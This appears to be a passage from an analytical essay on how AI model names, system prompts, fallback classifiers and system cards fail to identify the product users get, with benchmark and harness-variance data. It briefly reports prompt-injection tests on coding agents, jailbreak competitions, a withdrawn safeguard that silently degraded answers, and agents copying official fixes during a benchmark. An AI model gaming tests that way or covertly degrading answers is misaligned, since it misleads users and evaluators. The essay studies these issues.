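| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | The same | Extra classifiers on Fable 5 only |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and its healthcare configuration | Apparently the same | A clinical harness in the second |
| Claude Fable 5, June to August 2026 | Unchanged | Classifiers changed |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | Changed, then restored | System prompt edited |
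| `chat-latest`, May to November 2026 | Changed with the ChatGPT model | Not specified |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview 03-25, May 2025 | Redirected to the 05-06 version | Not specified |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 | Unclear | Image bug fixed |

### When another model answers for Fable 5

If a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an Opus model may answer instead. How users find out depends on where they use the model. The Claude apps, including Claude Code, switch automatically by default, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. They show a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can turn switching off, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation.

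The notice matters because users may have no reason to expect a switch. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch. The replacement model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, but this has changed since June. Anthropic now uses Claude Opus 5 for blocked requests about biology or frontier AI development and keeps Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. It provides no replacement for attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

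In the Messages API, which developers use to send requests to Claude, Anthropic does not switch models by default. The developer receives the refusal as a successful response, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The `model` field still contains `claude-fable-5`. Software that checks only for error codes would treat the refusal as a normal but empty answer.

Developers can opt in to a fallback on Anthropic's servers. They either name up to three replacement models or let Anthropic choose one according to the category. After a switch, the response's `model` field names the model that produced the answer, a marker in the content shows where and why one model took over from another, and a usage list contains every attempt.

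This record is far more detailed than a model name, but a developer can still misread it. After a fallback, the API may send the rest of the conversation straight to the replacement model for about an hour. Those later answers have no marker, because no model declined them, so the developer has to check the `model` field or the usage list. A developer can also misread the record when the API sends an answer piece by piece and a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through, because the first piece lists Fable 5 as the model even though Opus writes the rest.

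A developer who lets Anthropic choose the replacement model also accepts that the choice may change. Anthropic does not publish which replacement it uses for each model, and it updates its recommendations without asking developers to change their code. The response identifies the model that answered and the category of the refusal, but not the version of the classifier that made the decision.

Safety testers also need to know which model produced each answer, since an answer from Opus is little evidence about Fable 5's weights. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), records this. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect ignores the fallback setting when a test runs through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. A test of "Fable 5" could therefore produce Opus answers on Anthropic's API and refusals on those clouds.

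### Published and leaked system prompts

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its web and mobile apps in an archive, *System Prompts*, with entries going back to July 2024. The archive does not cover the API or Claude Code, so it would not have shown users the word limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026. Some older models have several entries, with the changes in bold. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, has three from September 2025 to January 2026.

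Anthropic lists only one prompt entry for each model since the 4.6 generation, explaining that each model ID is a single fixed snapshot. This is a poor reason, since the prompt isn't part of the snapshot. Anthropic has also revised the Opus 5 prompt since its first entry, dated July 24. If each new version replaces the old entry, readers can see the current prompt but not what changed.

A fuller history can show changes in policy. Neumann and colleagues point out that within months, Anthropic's prompts went from permitting some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to forbidding graphic content of that kind. xAI publishes prompts for its Grok chatbot on GitHub, which records each published edit. In July 2025, after Grok produced racist posts, xAI blamed unauthorized changes to the prompt. On July 9 it deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and on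 July 12 it added a line allowing them if they were well substantiated. Three days later it added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. Someone who knew only that they were using Grok could not have told these versions apart.

Published prompts may also leave out most of the instructions that the model receives. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) studied 407 system prompts from 62 companies, taken from four public collections in June and July 2026. Anthropic had officially published 31 of them, and the other 376 were leaked or reconstructed. A simple program that sorted paragraphs by vocabulary assigned about 58% of the words to tools and procedures and only 5% to safety policy. Emphatic rules, with words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", concerned tools 11 times as often as harmful content. These figures are rough,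 because the program classified only 35 of 48 paragraphs correctly in an automated check.

The study includes both a published and a leaked prompt for each of five Claude models:

| Model | Published words | Leaked words | Ratio | Published text found in the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 6.5 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 5.0 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 5.8 | 76% |
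| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 7.4 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 8.1 | 38% |

The last column gives the share of five-word sequences in the published prompt that also occur in the leaked one. The share is high for four models, which suggests that those leaks contain the real prompt plus much other text, mostly about tools. It is lower for Sonnet 4.6, perhaps because the two texts come from different dates.

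On average, safety policy takes up 34.5% of the published prompts and 8.9% of the leaked ones. But the leaked prompts are much longer, so they average roughly 1,800 words on safety, compared with 1,060 in the published versions. Anthropic may therefore be leaving some safety instructions, as well as tool descriptions, out of the published versions, although the program's errors could account for part of the difference.

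Patsakis and colleagues warn that they could not verify whether the leaked files were faithful, complete or correctly dated. Of the 407 files, 341 had no matching copy in any other collection. Leaks are especially unreliable as a version history. The published prompts changed by an average of about 1,300 to 1,400 words from one Claude release to the next, counting additions and deletions. In a series of leaked Claude prompts, the average was about 15,000. Some of the leaked prompts' variation may reflect real changes to the tools, but people may also have extracted different portions of the prompt or had different features switched on.

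Even an accurate prompt is a limited guide to behavior. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared the Fable 5 prompt with a leaked one for Fable 5.1. The newer prompt lacked an earlier passage against encouraging people to rely too much on Claude, and Breunig could not tell why Anthropic had removed it. The deletion might have changed the model's behavior, but Breunig notes that training often makes an old instruction unnecessary. Because Anthropic changed the weights at the same time, comparing the two prompts can't show which explanation is right.

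Neumann and colleagues argue that many users know little about these instructions because most providers keep them confidential and tell their models not to reveal them. People may then blame the model for behavior that comes from the prompt. In a survey of 109 people, respondents overwhelmingly wanted transparency about system prompts. They also wanted some control, though how much and what kind depended on the behavior in question. Privacy and freedom from bias were among the values they most wanted prompts to reflect. The sample is small, and people who want a prompt to be public may not be willing to read 20,000 words of it.

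Providers can have legitimate reasons to keep prompts secret, such as protecting proprietary methods and making safeguards harder to get around. But a provider could number or date each version of a prompt without publishing its text, so users would at least know when the prompt had changed.

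## What do system cards actually describe?

Model names give little information about the configuration, so anyone who wants to know what a company tested before a release has to read its system card, a public report on testing and safety that usually comes out with the model. Much of the testing in Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards concerns the model without the product's filters, and sometimes without any system prompt, although the term "system card" suggests an account of the whole product. The results that do cover the product apply only to the version tested on a particular date.

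### How the documents began

Documents of this kind at first described only the model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that each trained model come with a short document giving its version, intended uses and performance for different groups of people. The paper's examples were a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores comments for toxicity. Each did one narrow task, so the model was nearly the whole product.

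Researchers at IBM chose a larger unit, the AI service, at about the same time. In *FactSheets* (2019), Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues adapted the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that a product meets certain standards. One service can combine several models trained on different data, so documents about each model would describe the components but not the service that a customer pays for.

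Meta introduced system cards in 2022 to describe groups of models and ordinary software that work together, and its first example was the ranking of posts in Instagram's feed. Many models contribute to that ranking, so a card for any one of them would have explained little of what a user saw.

OpenAI adopted the idea the same year for DALL-E 2, its image generator. It documented the preview as people could use it, including the filters on prompts and uploaded images and the limits on who had access. In its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), OpenAI still said that it often analyzed the system, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring. But it mainly compared an early version of GPT-4 with the launch version, whose weights differed because OpenAI had trained it further to be helpful and harmless. The report was therefore largely about one model, although Meta had introduced the term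 "system card" for a feed built from many.

### GPT-5, several models under one name

OpenAI had more reason to describe a system when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, because the product consisted of several models and a router. In the GPT-5 card, it called the fast model gpt-5-main and the slower reasoning model gpt-5-thinking. Both had mini versions, and developers could also use a nano version. The reasoning model was called gpt-5-thinking-pro when it ran with more parallel computation. OpenAI presented each of these as the successor to an older model, such as GPT-4o for gpt-5-main and o3 for gpt-5-thinking. It reported most safety results separately for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking.

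The separate model scores told readers a good deal about the models but less about ChatGPT, where a router chose which model answered each request. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fast model fails on 4% of some kind of request and the reasoning model on 1%. If the router sends 80% of those requests to the fast model, the product fails on 3.4%. If OpenAI retrains the router to split them evenly, the product's failure rate falls to 2.5%, though neither model's score has changed. To calculate the rate for the real product, readers would have needed the router's split for each kind of request. The system card did not give that split, and OpenAI kept changing it.

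OpenAI documented one later change to the models in an October 2025 addendum, which compared the August 15 and October 3 versions of ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model in sensitive conversations, such as those about self-harm. The addendum let readers distinguish the two versions, which had the same product name.

Settings raise the same difficulty when the weights are fixed. According to the site 4o4-ai, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses parallel computation, separately only where that setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. This avoids a lot of duplicate testing, but it relies on OpenAI to guess where the setting matters, and Anthropic's experience with the word limit in Claude Code shows that such guesses can be wrong.

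### Which Claude did Anthropic test?

The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, 2026, is more than 300 pages long and introduces them as two configurations of one new model. Anthropic chose which configuration to test case by case and noted each choice. It tested Mythos 5 to show what the weights can do and Fable 5 to show what the public gets. For some tests it instead used a helpful-only snapshot, a version with little or none of the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide the extent of the model's knowledge about weapons.

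| Test area | Helpful-only snapshot | Mythos 5, no safeguards | Fable 5, API or test harness | Fable 5, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons, automated tests | Yes | | | |
| Biological and chemical weapons, expert trials | Mostly | | | |
| Novel biological weapons, automated tests | | Yes | | |
| Cyberattack capability | | Yes | | |
| Resistance of cyber safeguards to jailbreaks | | | Yes | |
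| Harmful requests, child safety, self-harm | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Political even-handedness | | | | Yes |
| Social bias in answers | | Yes | | |
| Malicious coding and computer use | | Yes | | |
| Running an influence campaign | Yes | Refused | | |
| Hidden instructions in files and web pages | | Yes, also with added defenses | | |
| Alignment | Some | Most | Some | |
| Capabilities | | Most | Some | |

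The first column complicates the idea of one model in two configurations, because a helpful-only snapshot has different weights from the model that customers use. The snapshot in the expert trials also came from an earlier stage of training. Anthropic did not directly compare its performance with the final model's, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. That is plausible, since training a model to refuse should not remove much of its knowledge. Still, some of the evidence on biological weapons comes from weights that no customer can use. UK AISI also used early snapshots to assess the model's hacking ability.

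A model tested with "no safeguards" is still tested in some configuration. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 would help with malicious coding, it used Claude Code's system prompt and standard tools. The model might have refused the same requests at a different rate in another coding tool. The alignment tests, which check for problems such as deception or hidden goals, used a variety of harnesses and prompts, mostly without reproducing any particular Anthropic product.

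The jailbreak tests came closer to the public product, but many of them targeted a different model. Anthropic and the security firm Gray Swan ran a public competition to attack Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's, which had received about 100,000 attempts by June 5. A private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000. The safeguards could not be identical because they include a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations. Each model has its own activations, so Anthropic had to train a new probe for Opus 4.8, using the same data. The probe is separate from the model, so a provider can change it without changing the weights, but must retrain it if the weights change. Documenting the model and its safeguards separately could leave out this dependence.

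Anthropic wrote that the alignment assessment "focuses on the model itself". The main audit consisted of about 2,900 investigations of Mythos 5. In each one, another model probed Mythos 5 through many conversations. A smaller audit of about 440 investigations tested Fable 5 with its classifiers and fallback active, and covered only attempts at misuse. In the launch announcement, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5's alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's because the underlying model is the same.

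The inference works for the answers that Fable 5's weights produce, but Anthropic acknowledged in the card that Fable's behavior would generally be a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's, since Opus handles blocked requests. When it considered how Fable 5 might undermine other AI developers or governments, it discussed only Mythos 5's share and relied on the Opus 4.8 card for the rest. A reader who wants the full picture therefore needs both cards, and a third now that Anthropic sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5. Apart from the small audit, the alignment results also give little idea of what happens when a conversation switches models partway through.

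One outside test avoids this problem. Andon Labs had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business, and Anthropic noted that no part of the test triggered the fallback. A reader can therefore apply the result to the weights as well as to Fable 5 in that simulation.

The capabilities of the two configurations are harder to compare than the layout of the card's summary table suggests, because only 4 of its 26 rows have a score for both. On a benchmark of legal work, Mythos 5 was scored on the public tasks and Fable 5 on a separate held-out set, so the gap between 16.9 and 13.3 does not measure the effect of the safeguards. Fable 5's scores also include any answers from Opus.

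Anthropic called the claude.ai results a "point-in-time snapshot" from early June because prompts and classifiers differ by surface and change independently. The label is honest, but the date is the only identifier readers get, and it is a weak one when a company can change its safeguards twice in a month.

### A safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic changed one of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of launch. At launch, most of the new classifiers blocked requests openly. But for requests about building frontier AI models, such as help with large-scale training or AI chip design, Anthropic made Claude less effective without telling the user. The methods included altering the request and steering the model's internal activations while it wrote. Anthropic stated in the original system card that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

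Anthropic's reason was that Fable 5 might speed up other developers building equally risky models with weaker safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the companies most willing to break the terms would be the ones to gain. There is also a case for hiding such a measure, because a visible block shows a determined user which wording triggers the classifier, so the provider has to block a wider range of requests.

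Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Willison objected to a model that would silently corrupt its replies, and thought this was the first time Anthropic had announced such a thing. The small percentage did little to reassure people who work on machine learning, because they could not tell whether a poor answer was an ordinary mistake or a deliberate one. A researcher comparing Fable 5 with another model on such work could have unknowingly published a wrong result.

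People learned about the safeguard from the system card. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* complained partly that such a damaging disclosure was deep in the card, while the launch publicity stressed that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Still, without the card, outsiders might not have learned about the safeguard at all, because neither the model name nor the API response would have shown it.

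On June 11, after widespread protest, Anthropic replaced the hidden intervention with a visible fallback to an Opus model and apologized in a statement to Wired, which Tech Jack Solutions quotes. That site describes the first version as a silent fallback to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's own record suggests otherwise. The original wording was about limiting Claude's effectiveness, and the revised card presents forwarding requests to a less capable model as the replacement.

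The card's changelog describes the revision in unusual detail. Anthropic rewrote the description of the safeguard and removed a footnote about the alignment of models that had the earlier version. It also deleted the word "further" from one passage, because the safeguard no longer differed in kind from the others. It kept some discussion of the first version in the section on the model's welfare, where it reports that Mythos 5 preferred the replacement. The changelog does not preserve the original description, so readers of the revised edition can see that Anthropic changed the safeguard, but they need an old copy or a quotation from one to find the exact wording.

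The model's name stayed the same throughout, so a developer's log that recorded only `claude-fable-5` would not have shown the switch.

Most of the other entries in the changelog correct the document. Anthropic had printed "Mythos" instead of "Fable" on several figures and given the wrong effort level for one result. On June 25 it changed the description of alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low", to match the detailed analysis. The summary and the relevant chapter had given different risk ratings for 16 days.

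The June editions of the card don't cover later changes to the product. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 after an Amazon report on a jailbreak prompted the US government to issue an export control directive. It announced the model's return and new safeguards in a separate post, with a timeline of the changes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reasonably called the result "a new version of Fable 5", though Anthropic had no version number for it.

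The new biology classifier in August also had its own post. In it, Anthropic explained that it had rewritten the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. This was a small safety assessment of a changed system, but someone who started from the June card would have had to know to look for it.

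### The September cards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are again two names for the same weights. In the system card of September 1, 2026, Anthropic again says which configuration it tested in each section. It also devotes more space to the system than it did in June, with sections on how well the cyber safeguards cover harmful requests, how they treat defensive coding, and what effect the fallback has.

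The name "Mythos 5.1" has more than one meaning there. It means the model with no safeguards in the explanation of the tests, but in the description of the release it means the model with safeguards that Anthropic relaxes for vetted users according to their field. Biologists can apply through one program, and a program for security specialists was to follow. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and is open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers. A score for Mythos 5.1 without safeguards is a useful worst case for all these users, but it may not be the score of any system they use.

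The safeguards have no version numbers either, so it is unclear which ones Anthropic means when it says that Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards that it deployed with Fable 5. By September, Fable 5 had had at least two biology classifiers, the broad one from June and the retrained one from August. Anthropic seems more likely to mean the August classifier, since it had replaced the June one for blocking too much, but the statement fits both. Anthropic is more precise about cybersecurity, saying that the new safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did "at launch".

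OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, also mixes configurations. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards. Its jailbreak tests also attacked the model directly, and OpenAI warns that they measure only one layer of protection. It tested behavior toward teenagers with the protections for under-18s in place. For conversations in which signs of self-harm or violence emerge gradually, it also tested the model with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. In some tests, the model had tools, such as connections to services through which it could take actions.

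One of Astra's new features makes an average score harder to interpret. OpenAI trained the model so that it can refuse a broader range of risky requests when the system flags a user as potentially high-risk. The weights are the same for everyone, but two people who send the same message may get different answers if only one of them has been flagged. For flagged users, the flag is part of the configuration, so a test without it would measure the behavior that other users get.

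The card also discloses that OpenAI generally compares Astra with the latest versions of older models, which may differ from the versions it tested at their launch. "GPT-5.6 Sol" in September's tables could therefore be a later version than the one in GPT-5.6 Sol's own card. This is a fair way to show customers what they would gain by switching, but it is less helpful to someone trying to follow one model over time, because both cards use the same label.

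OpenAI updated the Astra card on three days in its first month. On September 9 it clarified the limits of its alignment tests and redefined one measure. On September 22 it corrected some health scores after finding a misconfigured test, and added an appendix on the GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna models. On September 29 it added another appendix on dots, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. By then the card, though named after one model, covered three models and an agent product.

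However, the log has no entry for the September 25 repair to image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, although OpenAI was still editing the card four days later. API customers could learn of the repair from the API changelog, but a reader of the card would not know that some of its evidence might be out of date.

Google still uses the older term, "model card". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) includes a notice that Google may update its model cards, for instance with new evaluations "as the model is improved or revised". This implies that a revised model can keep its name and its card. The cards only summarize Google DeepMind's evaluations of severe risks, and the full results are published in separate safety reports.

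Google DeepMind used such an update to distinguish two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the model's card, renaming the earlier one "Experimental (03-25)" and the newer one "Preview (05-06)". Google had redirected the March name in the API to the May version, so readers of the card could tell the two apart more easily than developers who relied on the name in their code.

### Is the bare model the right thing to document?

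Developers have good reasons to test without the product's safeguards. Anthropic argues that if a classifier blocks a malicious request before Fable 5 answers, the test cannot show what the model would have done. Perfect scores might then reflect a strict filter in front of a model that would have complied, and a comparison with last year's model would be partly a comparison of filters. OpenAI says it leaves its safeguards off to make sure that the model's own behavior is good enough.

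The argument about comparison holds for filters but is weaker for the rest of the configuration. An agent cannot take Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests coding in a command line, without a harness, so there is no score for the model alone. Anthropic switched harnesses for this test because the old one produced 2.7 times as many timeouts at one effort level. GPT-5.5 scored 81% in the new harness when the benchmark's maintainers ran it and 83% when Anthropic did, with the same settings on different computers. In OpenAI's own Codex harness it scored 83.4%. These gaps are small, but they are as large as some differences between competing models.

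Comparing models requires a fixed configuration. An empty system prompt is the simplest choice, but testers could equally use a standard prompt for every model. The test itself must also stay fixed, and developers often change it. Anthropic routinely updates its evaluations, and OpenAI advises readers not to compare its tables directly with scores from earlier cards. In practice, the comparisons hold within one card, where the developer has rerun the older models. The developer could also rerun them with a product's prompt.

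Anthropic also regards Mythos 5 as the "more conservative view" of behavior, because the product's prompt and filters usually reduce harm. But Fable 5 refused unnecessarily more often on claude.ai, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse there in long child-safety conversations. A score for the model alone is therefore a lower limit on the product's safety only if everything added to the model helps.

Adding the fallback can make the system less secure. Anthropic tested how often an automated attacker could take over a coding agent by hiding instructions in the material the agent reads. With reasoning switched on and no extra defenses, the attacks succeeded in 0.45% of attempts on Mythos 5 and 7.03% on Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 inherits Mythos 5's resistance and is the company's most robust generally available model. But when a classifier has passed a coding session to Opus, the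 user has Opus's resistance, so the bare model's score is too optimistic, at least until the extra defenses are applied.

A better argument for assessing the bare model is that developers use it through the API without claude.ai's system prompt, so results without a prompt show them what they have to add. In one example from the card, Claude's training included NEDA's eating disorder helpline, which no longer operates. The claude.ai prompt directs people to a different helpline, but the model may still suggest the old one through the API. Anthropic warns developers about this and encourages them to add their own safeguards. Developers most needed to know about the problem, and a report that covered only the claude.ai product would not have shown it to them.

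Prompts and classifiers change faster than models, and nobody would read a new 300-page card after every edit. But Anthropic wrote that testing the resistance of Fable 5's safeguards to attack was essential to showing that the model was safe enough for general use. The general release therefore depended on the part of the evidence that was likely to go out of date first. Anthropic could update that part without issuing a new card. OpenAI's log entries are a sentence or two long, and a similar dated entry could link to Anthropic's existing blog post about its retrained biology classifier.

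## Do test results for a model carry over to the product built on it?

How far a test result carries over depends on what the test measured. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as repairing a fault in a large program. Their results carry over best, provided that the product has decent software around the model and nothing that blocks the task. Tests of tendencies measure how often a model does something when it could do otherwise, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. These results are less stable. Filter tests measure what share of harmful requests a classifier stops, but that average is a poor guide to how the filter performs when people try to get around it.

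### What a capability score measures

Every score belongs to a system, because somebody has to supply at least a prompt and often a set of tools. Developers usually try several setups and publish the score of a good one. A published score is therefore, on one view, roughly the maximum over all the systems that could be built on the model:

score(m) ≈ max φ(s) for s in S(m)

Here m is the model, φ(s) is the score of system s, and S(m) is the set of systems built on m that the test allows. For example, a mathematics test may forbid calculators, which makes S(m) smaller.

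If this were exactly right, a low score on a dangerous skill would be reassuring about every product built on the model, because none of them could do better. The same idea explains why safety researchers test models with prompts that no normal product would use. They want to know whether any system built on the model would behave badly.

But nobody can search the whole of S(m), and developers often have a good reason not to try. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, Anthropic used the same fixed harness for every model so that the scores would be comparable. The published number is then the score of one system, s₀, and all that follows is

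φ(s₀) ≤ max φ(s)

So the score shows that the weights can do at least this well, luck aside. A product built on them may do better, or it may do worse if its software is worse than the software used in the test. In Anthropic's June results, for example, Claude Mythos 5 working alone scored 88.0% on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. Several copies working together scored 93.3%, so 88.0% was not the limit of those weights.

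The approximation can also be too high. Scores vary from run to run, so a developer who tries many setups and publishes the best score is probably also publishing some good luck. The claim does not cover tendencies. A harmlessness score from a test with no system prompt is not a maximum, because nobody searched for the prompt that makes the model behave best or worst. The claim also does not cover a product that falls back to a second model, because such a product is not in S(m).

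### How much the harness moves a score

In 2025, researchers often found large differences when they kept the model and changed only the harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 trials of 9 models on 9 benchmarks, and on some of these it compares a harness written for the benchmark with a general-purpose one. The specialized harness did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a set of software repairs and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with one harness and OpenAI's models with another.

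The team soon learned that one model could do much more than tests in the team's own harness had shown. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% on CORE-Bench Hard when Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code, compared with 42% in the team's CORE-Agent harness. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* results show that other Claude models gained less from Claude Code, and one did worse.

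| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Each score comes from a single run of 45 tasks. Opus 4.1's drop was only four tasks and could be chance, but Opus 4.5's gain was 16. The team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. If the tuning explanation is right, the 78% partly reflects how well the model and harness work together. The team then corrected some grading errors, which raised the score to 95% without any change to the model or the harness.

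Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the harder SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

Epoch AI also found that the service running a model can have a large effect on its score. Some services cut answers off early or returned empty ones. When Epoch AI reached an open model on Amazon Bedrock through an intermediary, the effort setting never reached the model, so it scored the same at all three effort levels. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own API and a more widely used format. A company that builds on an open model may therefore get less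 than the published score even if it copies the harness exactly.

The test setup can have its own version number. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores rose significantly, so the organization named the new setup version 2.0.0 and left older results out of its default graph.

Most of the early comparisons have a weakness in common, which is that the researchers ran each combination only once. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified spread by up to 6 points. They therefore compared each change of harness with a plain rerun. They put seven models through Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. These are the results for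 four of the models on the 45 hardest tasks, with one number for each run:

| Tasks solved out of 45 | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

At the median, changing the harness reversed the outcome of about 13% of these tasks, and rerunning the same harness reversed about as many. Liu and Han also ran four models on 445 easier tasks, where smaller differences would show. In 8 of the 12 comparisons between two harnesses, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends the model a long system prompt and many tools, while mini-SWE-agent sends almost nothing.

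A few pairings did show a real effect. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses, apparently because the model's responses hit a length limit and OpenCode does not continue them. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks over two runs. An engineer who tested OpenCode with only one of these models would have been wrong about how it performs with the other.

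Other studies also found that the choice of model usually matters more than the harness. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the range of scores attributable to the model was 5.2 times as large as the range attributable to the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 32% of the variation in success to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the harness. These are averages, though, and a harness that helps one model and hurts another can have an average effect near zero. Someone building a product needs to know how their particular model and harness perform together.

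The larger effects from 2025 are probably real too. CORE-Agent was a research harness, whereas Liu and Han compared finished products that thousands of people had already debugged. Scores also depend on how fully the harness is connected to the benchmark. In one study Liu and Han cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Newer models may also need less help from the harness, but the evidence is mixed. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which ran ten models in seven harnesses, stronger models varied less between harnesses when a pass required 80% of the credit (a correlation of −0.73), but this pattern disappeared when a pass required full credit (+0.16).

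A coding product with a mature harness will probably score within about five points of the model's published score. Its cost is much harder to predict. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another.

Access to tools can change what a test score measures. Liu and Han first gave the agents web access, and in 71% of trials the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and cut off the internet. A customer might be delighted if a coding tool found an existing fix, so the product may be better at such work than the offline score suggests.

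### Capabilities that the product blocks

None of these experiments included a classifier that stops the model partway. Claude Fable 5 has several, so it shows what happens to a capability that the developer wants to keep out of a product. The classifiers make almost no difference on ordinary programming. Fable 5 scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro, and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. But ProgramBench requires a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form, which Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block. Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93% on that benchmark, depending on the number of attempts, and Anthropic did not report a score for Fable 5.

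Anthropic did not report Fable 5's scores on hacking tests. It ran Mythos 5 on ExploitBench and checked how often Fable 5's safeguards would have intervened. The safeguard classifiers flagged 407 of the 410 episodes and also fired consistently on Anthropic's other hacking tests. Flagged requests normally go to Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5's performance on such tasks is "nearly identical to Opus 4.8".

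This matters because Mythos 5 captured an average of 10.75 of ExploitBench's 16 milestones, while Opus 4.8 captured only 5.56. Anthropic's conclusion is plausible, but the safeguards took an average of 27 turns to flag an episode. If Opus 4.8 then continues the same conversation, it starts with whatever the stronger model has already worked out. Testing whether that helps would require running Fable 5 with the fallback switched on. The 407 flags also come from a benchmark in which nobody was trying to avoid the classifiers.

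### Why tendencies are harder to carry over

A single success shows that a model has a capability, but a tendency is how often the model behaves a certain way, and that depends on the configuration. For example, the claude.ai system prompt changed Fable 5's rate of appropriate responses in conversations about self-harm by 38 percentage points.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether the harness has similar effects. Six leading models answered benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each model answered directly through its API and in three harnesses, giving 60,112 scored answers in total. A harness that alternates between reasoning and actions and one that uses several agents each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Both effects were within the 2-point margin that Gringras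 had set in advance as too small to matter.

The remaining harness, called map-reduce, lowered the score by 7.3 points. It splits a task into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. It usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 had options before the split, but each copy received them for at most five questions. Without the options, the copies answered open-ended questions, and a final step turned their answers into a choice.

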